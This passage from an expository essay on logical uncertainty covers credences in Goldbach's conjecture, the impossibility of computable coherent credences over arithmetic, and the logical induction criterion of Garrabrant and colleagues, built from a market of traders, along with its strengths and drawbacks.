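If she thinks that hidden structure would probably show itself only at enormous numbers, as it may with the logarithmic integral, she might give it a 1 per cent chance of having appeared by now. Her credence then rises only to 0.9505. Under either assumption, two billion billion successful checks raise her credence much less than the heuristic argument did, because they would be nearly as likely if the only rival hypothesis she still takes seriously were true.

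The number of pairs for each even number is better evidence than the fact that each has at least one. If some structure left an even number with none of its expected 10^15 pairs, it would probably also change the counts for other numbers, and the counts up to 2^40 closely fit the corrected formula. But "probably" is again a judgement about structures nobody has described.

The 0.05 is harder to justify. The natural evidence for it is the record of similar arguments about questions that mathematicians have since settled. Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. That figure roughly measures how often such arguments are available, not how often they are right. Among the settled cases above, the method succeeded for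 Euler's conjecture and for Fermat's equation with exponents above 3, and failed for the cubes and for Pólya's conjecture. These cases aren't a fair sample either, because people remember them for being striking. A Bayesian can therefore defend a high credence in Goldbach's conjecture, but not one nearly as close to 1 as the heuristic calculation gives.

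## Can a computer hold reasonable probabilities for the statements of arithmetic?

A computer that reasoned about mathematics in general would need a credence for every sentence in the language of arithmetic, not just for a single statement such as Goldbach's conjecture. Ideally, these credences would be coherent, with probability 1 for everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves, and a program could calculate them. Mercier and colleagues prove that no credences can be both coherent in this sense and computable. If the credences must also satisfy the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a universal statement to the probabilities of its instances, no program can even approach them by successive guesses.

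### Certainty about all of arithmetic

A believer who gives probability 1 to PA's theorems and satisfies the Gaifman condition already has the correct credence in Goldbach's conjecture, whether or not anyone could ever prove it. PA can reproduce any finite calculation, so if the conjecture is false, PA refutes it and her credence is 0. If the conjecture is true, PA proves every instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture.

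The twin prime conjecture has one more quantifier, because each of its instances claims that a suitable pair of primes exists. The negation of each instance is a statement of Goldbach's type, so her credence in each instance already matches the truth. By the Gaifman condition, her credence in the whole conjecture does too. Repeating this step one quantifier at a time covers every sentence of arithmetic, so her credences equal the truth values in the standard model and she has no uncertainty about arithmetic left.

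Tarski's theorem implies that such credences are neither computable nor limit computable. If we number the sentences of arithmetic, formulas about numbers can also be about sentences. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers of the true sentences. If one were, we could write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula is false of that sentence's own number, which is a contradiction. The believer gives credence 1 to exactly the true sentences, so if arithmetic could define her credences, "has credence 1" would be a formula that Tarski ruled out. Arithmetic therefore can't define her credences, although it can define every computable function and every limit computable one.

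Gaifman and Snir had noticed the problem and proposed calling a prior definable if arithmetic can define its values for combinations of particular cases, such as "raven 5 is black and raven 8 is not", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this drops the arithmetic the language was supposed to contain. If we instead limit the believer to sentences below some level of complexity, her credences become computable only if every quantifier has a bound, as in "every number below 1,000", and a calculation can settle those sentences anyway.

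The Gaifman condition also conflicts with open-mindedness. Hutter and colleagues consider the requirement that every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence with a model, have positive probability. In a language whose only name is "Edward", the sentence "Edward is black and something is not black" has models, but each contains an unnamed object. The Gaifman condition makes "everything is black" exactly as probable as "Edward is black", so the conjunction has probability zero.

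Open-mindedness and the Gaifman condition also conflict in arithmetic. Gödel proved that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. "PA is inconsistent" is therefore true in some nonstandard model of PA, so an open-minded believer would give it a little credence. The Gaifman condition requires that credence to be 0.

Hutter and colleagues compromise by requiring positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model, roughly a model where any exception to a generalisation has a name. To build such a prior, they list these sentences, choose a separating model for each, and give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. This prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and can confirm every universal statement that has a separating model. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that it has no computable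 approximation (reported in Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016).

### Coherence without the condition

Mercier and colleagues next drop the Gaifman condition and require only that credences be consistent with what PA can prove. Theorems get probability 1, and if PA proves that two sentences are incompatible, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. There are limit computable credences that meet these requirements.

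The construction goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It accepts each sentence unless PA, together with the sentences accepted so far, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none and change its answer if it finds one. Changing an early answer can change later ones, so the program may revise its answer about the tenth sentence many times, but never more than 1,023, and every answer eventually becomes final.

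Conditionalisation can't change credences that are all 0 or 1, so Mercier and colleagues mix several of these constructions. Suppose one construction starts from the assumption that ravens 1 and 2 are both black, another that only raven 1 is, and a third that neither is, and that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The credence that raven 2 is black is then 1/2, and conditionalising on raven 1 being black raises it to 2/3.

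No program can calculate coherent credences. Suppose one could. We could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and build a list by adding either each sentence or its negation, keeping the list's joint probability above 0 at every step. At least one of the two choices must keep it positive, because the two resulting probabilities add up to the old one. We run the program to greater and greater precision until we find one that is positive, and add that sentence or negation to the list. The finished list is consistent, since a contradiction has probability 0. It contains every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem also has probability 0, and it settles every sentence. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, no program can produce such a list.

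Approximating the credences from below, as a program can do for Solomonoff's prior, would not help. The credence in a sentence is 1 minus the credence in its negation, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. A program that could approximate both from below could therefore compute both.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit computable credences useless in practice, because for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". Being right in the limit is also a weak recommendation. A program can give every sentence credence 0 and switch to 1 whenever it finds a proof. It will eventually give every theorem credence 1, but it will never raise a theorem's credence before finding a proof. The construction above has a different fault. If a sentence isn't settled by PA together with the sentences already accepted, it gets credence 1 if it comes before its negation in the list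 and 0 if it comes after.

Demski published a less arbitrary prior in 2012. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. Every sentence that PA doesn't refute has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first. A program can approach these probabilities by discarding combinations of sentences as it finds contradictions in them, and the limit is coherent. But at any finite time we have only the program's current guesses, and nothing guarantees that they are sensible before it has found the relevant proofs.

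### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set a standard for the guesses themselves. They imagine a market for shares in sentences. A share in Goldbach's conjecture pays $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 98 cents represents a credence of 0.98. Each day a program publishes new prices, which may be 0 for all but finitely many sentences.

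A deductive process is a program that produces a longer finite list of theorems every day. On day n, for example, it might list everything that PA can prove in at most n characters. A world marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it marks every sentence on that day's list as true. Early on, a world in which "every number is F" is true and "7 is F" is false may be plausible. It stops being plausible once the deductive process lists the logical axiom that connects the two sentences.

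A trader is a program that places an order each day, which may depend on the prices up to that day. Here is a trader's order from Garrabrant and colleagues' paper:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed 1 + 1 = 2, the trader's holdings are worth $3 in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 in those where it is false, so she gains at least 53 cents.

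A trader exploits the market if her possible losses stay below some fixed sum while her possible gains grow without limit. These losses and gains are calculated each day from the value of her holdings in every world that is still plausible. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem appeared on day 20, she would have risked $10 by then and would gain 50 cents on every share she bought afterwards.

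She can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and she buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each. She pays $5, and once the deductive process has listed "A or B", her shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A sequence of market prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

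This weakens the Dutch book argument in the way its critics asked for. In this market, a trader who knows the 10^100th digit of π can make only a limited profit, because the price will be right once the deductive process has listed the digit. To make an unlimited profit, she needs an efficient method that keeps finding new mistakes in the prices.

### Setting prices that nobody can exploit

The prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. This can make it impossible to set a price that no trader can exploit. For example, let K be the sentence "today's price for K is below 50 cents". A trader who buys K whenever its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes money at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such sudden switches by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither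 at some price in between.

The argument is similar for many sentences. A rule can adjust any set of prices by raising the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowering the price of each one she wants to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices she makes no trades, except perhaps buying at $1 or selling at $0, which can't earn her anything. A program can search for prices close enough to these that she gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most $1 in total.

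This deals with a single trader, but the market has to withstand infinitely many. The solution is to combine them into one firm. A program can list all the efficient traders by listing programs together with time limits. For each trader k and each whole number b, the firm employs a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars and scales down the copy's orders whenever they might lose more than that. It then multiplies those orders by 1/2^(k+b), so the whole firm can never lose more than $2.

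The program then sets prices so that the firm can gain at most $1. Suppose an efficient trader could exploit those prices. Her possible losses would stay below some budget b, so the copy with that budget would follow her orders in full and also gain without limit. Even after multiplication by 1/2^(k+b), its gains would eventually outweigh the $2 that the other copies can lose, so the firm would gain without limit too. This contradicts the $1 maximum, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

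Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't rule out this construction. The program that sets the prices is computable, but it only has to prevent efficient traders from exploiting those prices, not learn every computable pattern, and it may run for much longer than any of the traders.

### What the prices learn

The criterion mentions only trading, but a great deal follows from it. Each proof describes a trader who would exploit the market if the result failed. (The traders described here switch abruptly between buying and selling, and the full proofs replace them with continuous versions.)

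The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high. This result has no exceptions, whereas Bayesian credences, which converge for a similar reason, do so only with probability 1 according to the believer's own prior.

The limiting prices are coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had listed the theorem and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents each time. If A and B are incompatible but the price of "A or B" settled above the sum of their prices, she could sell shares of "A or B" and buy shares of A and of B.

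More surprisingly, prices can become accurate before proofs appear. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, takes longer and longer to run as n grows, and has no general proof that these are its only outputs. For each particular n, PA can prove "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" by working through the program's computation. The sentence is short, but its proof may be so long that it doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ or later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n still tends to $1. If it fell below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make more than a cent each time.

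The same holds for any list of theorems if an efficient program can write down the nth theorem by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced striking formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could check it.

The prices also reflect logical relations early. The day-n prices of "the output for n is 0", "the output for n is 1" and "the output for n is 2" approach a total of $1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which statement is true. When no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices follow frequencies. Suppose a sequence consists of digits of π so far out that no efficient method can predict them. If a tenth of them are 7s, and no efficient way of selecting among them gives a different frequency, the price of "the nth of these digits is a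 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

This gives a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9 before doing the calculation, which Hacking's rule did not. It also gives one answer to the question of which claims count as similar to a conjecture. An efficient trader can bet on any class of claims she can pick out, so the prices have to account for all these classes at once. But these results concern sequences and don't fix the price of a single conjecture on any given day.

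Correct prices can still differ from how often the sentences turn out to be true. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each block is tied to its own remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far would have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore promise that the frequency of truth will match the prices only where that frequency settles down, or where the results of earlier bets arrive soon enough to guide later ones.

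### When PA proves every instance but not the generalisation

For each n, let the nth sentence be "no proof in PA with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1". Assume, as nearly all mathematicians do, that PA proves only truths. PA can then prove each of these sentences by checking the finitely many possible proofs. An efficient program can write the sentences down, so the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1 as n grows, usually long before a search through all those proofs could finish.

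The generalisation is that no PA proof of any length ends in 0 = 1, which means PA is consistent. PA can neither prove nor refute this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting price for any undecided sentence lies strictly between $0 and $1.

The price of "PA is consistent" can't tend to $1. If it did, the price of "PA is inconsistent" would tend to $0. A trader with $1 could then spend 50 cents on a share of "PA is inconsistent" once the price fell to 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell to 25 cents, and so on. She could never lose more than her dollar, but she would collect more and more shares. PA never refutes "PA is inconsistent", so on every day some plausible world makes each of her shares worth $1, and her possible gains would grow without limit.

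For every n, the limiting price of the first n instances together is $1, but the limiting price of the generalisation is lower, so the Gaifman condition fails. The prices resemble the credences of the brother who thought that every named raven might be black and an unnamed one white. The market never rules out an exception at a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary one, which codes a "proof" of 0 = 1.

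Any computable method whose guesses converge to coherent credences must violate the Gaifman condition for some statements. Limit computable credences that satisfied the condition everywhere would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

The condition can be met for statements of Goldbach's type alone, because a program that guesses "true" until it finds a counterexample is eventually right about each of them. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a computable method can't be both coherent in the limit and certain of every true universal statement of this type.

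A machine that could tell whether any program will run for ever could calculate limit computable credences to any precision, because it could check whether a guess would ever change again by more than a given amount. It could also recognise all the true statements of Goldbach's type and add them to PA as axioms. If the credences gave all these axioms probability 1, the machine could follow the same steps as before, using the credences to build a complete and consistent list of sentences that includes the axioms. Gödel's argument rules this out too, because it applies to this machine and its longer list of axioms just as it applies to an ordinary program and PA. The guessing program avoids the problem only because it has no credences in more complicated sentences, with which its guesses would have to cohere.

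For Goldbach's conjecture, the limiting price is $1 if PA proves it and $0 if PA refutes it. If PA does neither, the limiting price is between the two, although the conjecture is then true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price of any sentence PA doesn't refute is at least C/2^k, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The limiting price of a sentence PA doesn't prove is below $1 by at least the same amount. The theorem gives no value for C, so we can't use it to tell whether the price of an undecided conjecture would end up near 1 cent or near 99.

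### The ravens again

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program can list an infinite set of sentences that is consistent with the axioms, the limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. One example they give is the axioms of set theory. If each axiom were treated as an independent coin toss, the probability of all of them would be 0, for the same reason that Popper's assumption that ravens are independent gave every law probability 0.

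The result applies to real ravens if we add a predicate to PA for "raven number n is black". A program can list "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, so the limiting probability of an endless run of black ravens is above 0. Someone who took the limiting probabilities as her prior and conditionalised on black ravens would therefore become almost certain that the next one will be black, as a user of Solomonoff's prior would.

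But she would never become almost certain of the law. A program can also list "the first n ravens are black and some raven is not" for every n. These sentences are consistent together, because the exception may have a nonstandard number, so their limiting prices stay above some positive number ε. If the law has prior p, its posterior after n black ravens is p/(p + L(n)), where L(n) is her credence in an exception after the first n ravens. Since L(n) never falls below ε, the posterior never exceeds p/(p + ε), which is less than 1, however many black ravens she sees.

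This is a real drawback, and whether it is a mistake depends on what one means by "all". A realist who is sure that only ordinary numbers exist will think the market wastes credence on objects that don't exist. She can use a deductive process for a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, which proves that PA is consistent, and the price of that sentence will then tend to $1. But set theory leaves its own consistency undecided, so the same problem arises for the sentence that says set theory is consistent.

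### Changing one's mind by thinking

A Bayesian changes her credences by conditionalising on what she observes. A logical inductor's prices also change without new observations, because each day it has more theorems, more traders and more time to calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional prices like conditional probabilities. The prices conditional on a sentence B form a logical inductor for the axioms with B added. But the market does not have to move to those prices when the deductive process lists B. In the invented numbers from Garber's example, the theory h has a probability of 0.20, "h implies e" has 0.23, and both together have 0.15. If the deductive process lists "h implies e" tomorrow, conditionalisation would raise h to 0.65. Tomorrow's price may be different, because the market will include new traders whose trades may reflect other arguments about h.

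Conditionalisation never raises a credence from 0, but a logical inductor may give a sentence a probability of 0 before evaluating it and a positive probability later.

These changes are still constrained. A Bayesian's credence today equals the credence she expects, on average, to have tomorrow, and logical inductors come to satisfy a version of this rule. Along any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, the difference between today's price and today's estimate of a later price tends to 0. If the market kept pricing conjectures at 50 cents while estimating their price in the near future at 60, a trader could profit from the gap. This resembles the requirement that a heuristic estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

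### Is this of any use?

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm gives a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of how to manage logical uncertainty, and they name its inefficient use of resources as one drawback. A direct search for prices would be hopeless even for 300 sentences, because pricing each one in whole cents from 0 to 100 allows more than 10^600 combinations. Keeping the traders within their budgets can also require checking exponentially many worlds. The algorithm prices sentences without regard to which ones matter for a decision, so it does not address I. J. Good's question of when further thought is worth the effort.

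The algorithm's good properties also hold only in the long run or in the limit, so even with a faster version, no one would know when to trust the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone replaces its prices on finitely many days with arbitrary values. For example, every price on day 23 could be 0. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day, and even the theorems about timely learning hold only from some unknown day onwards.

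Nobody could supply a general bound either. If a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit, the limiting prices would be computable, but no coherent credences in arithmetic are computable. Every method whose guesses converge to coherent credences therefore has this problem. This is a fair defence of logical induction against its rivals, but it doesn't make the prices more useful to someone who needs one today. Mercier and colleagues note that statisticians who rely on long-run results usually know how fast their estimates improve. Nobody has that information for limit computable credences in general.

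The restriction to polynomial-time traders is also open to question. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it partly for mathematical convenience, and they say that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. A pattern that only slower traders can detect may go unnoticed until its instances are proved. Defenders can reply that any standard for limited reasoners has to specify the limits, and that the main theorems don't depend on this exact choice. But the early prices also depend on the order in which the firm lists its traders and the weights it gives them. The criterion leaves these choices to the user, just as Solomonoff's theory leaves open the choice of universal machine.

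Mercier and colleagues say they are still unsure how to define computable credences that learn logic. One of their suggestions is to require only that someone who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, be certain of B. Logical induction instead uses daily prices that a program can calculate exactly. These prices may be incoherent on any given day, and only their limit, which no program can calculate, is sure to obey the laws of probability.
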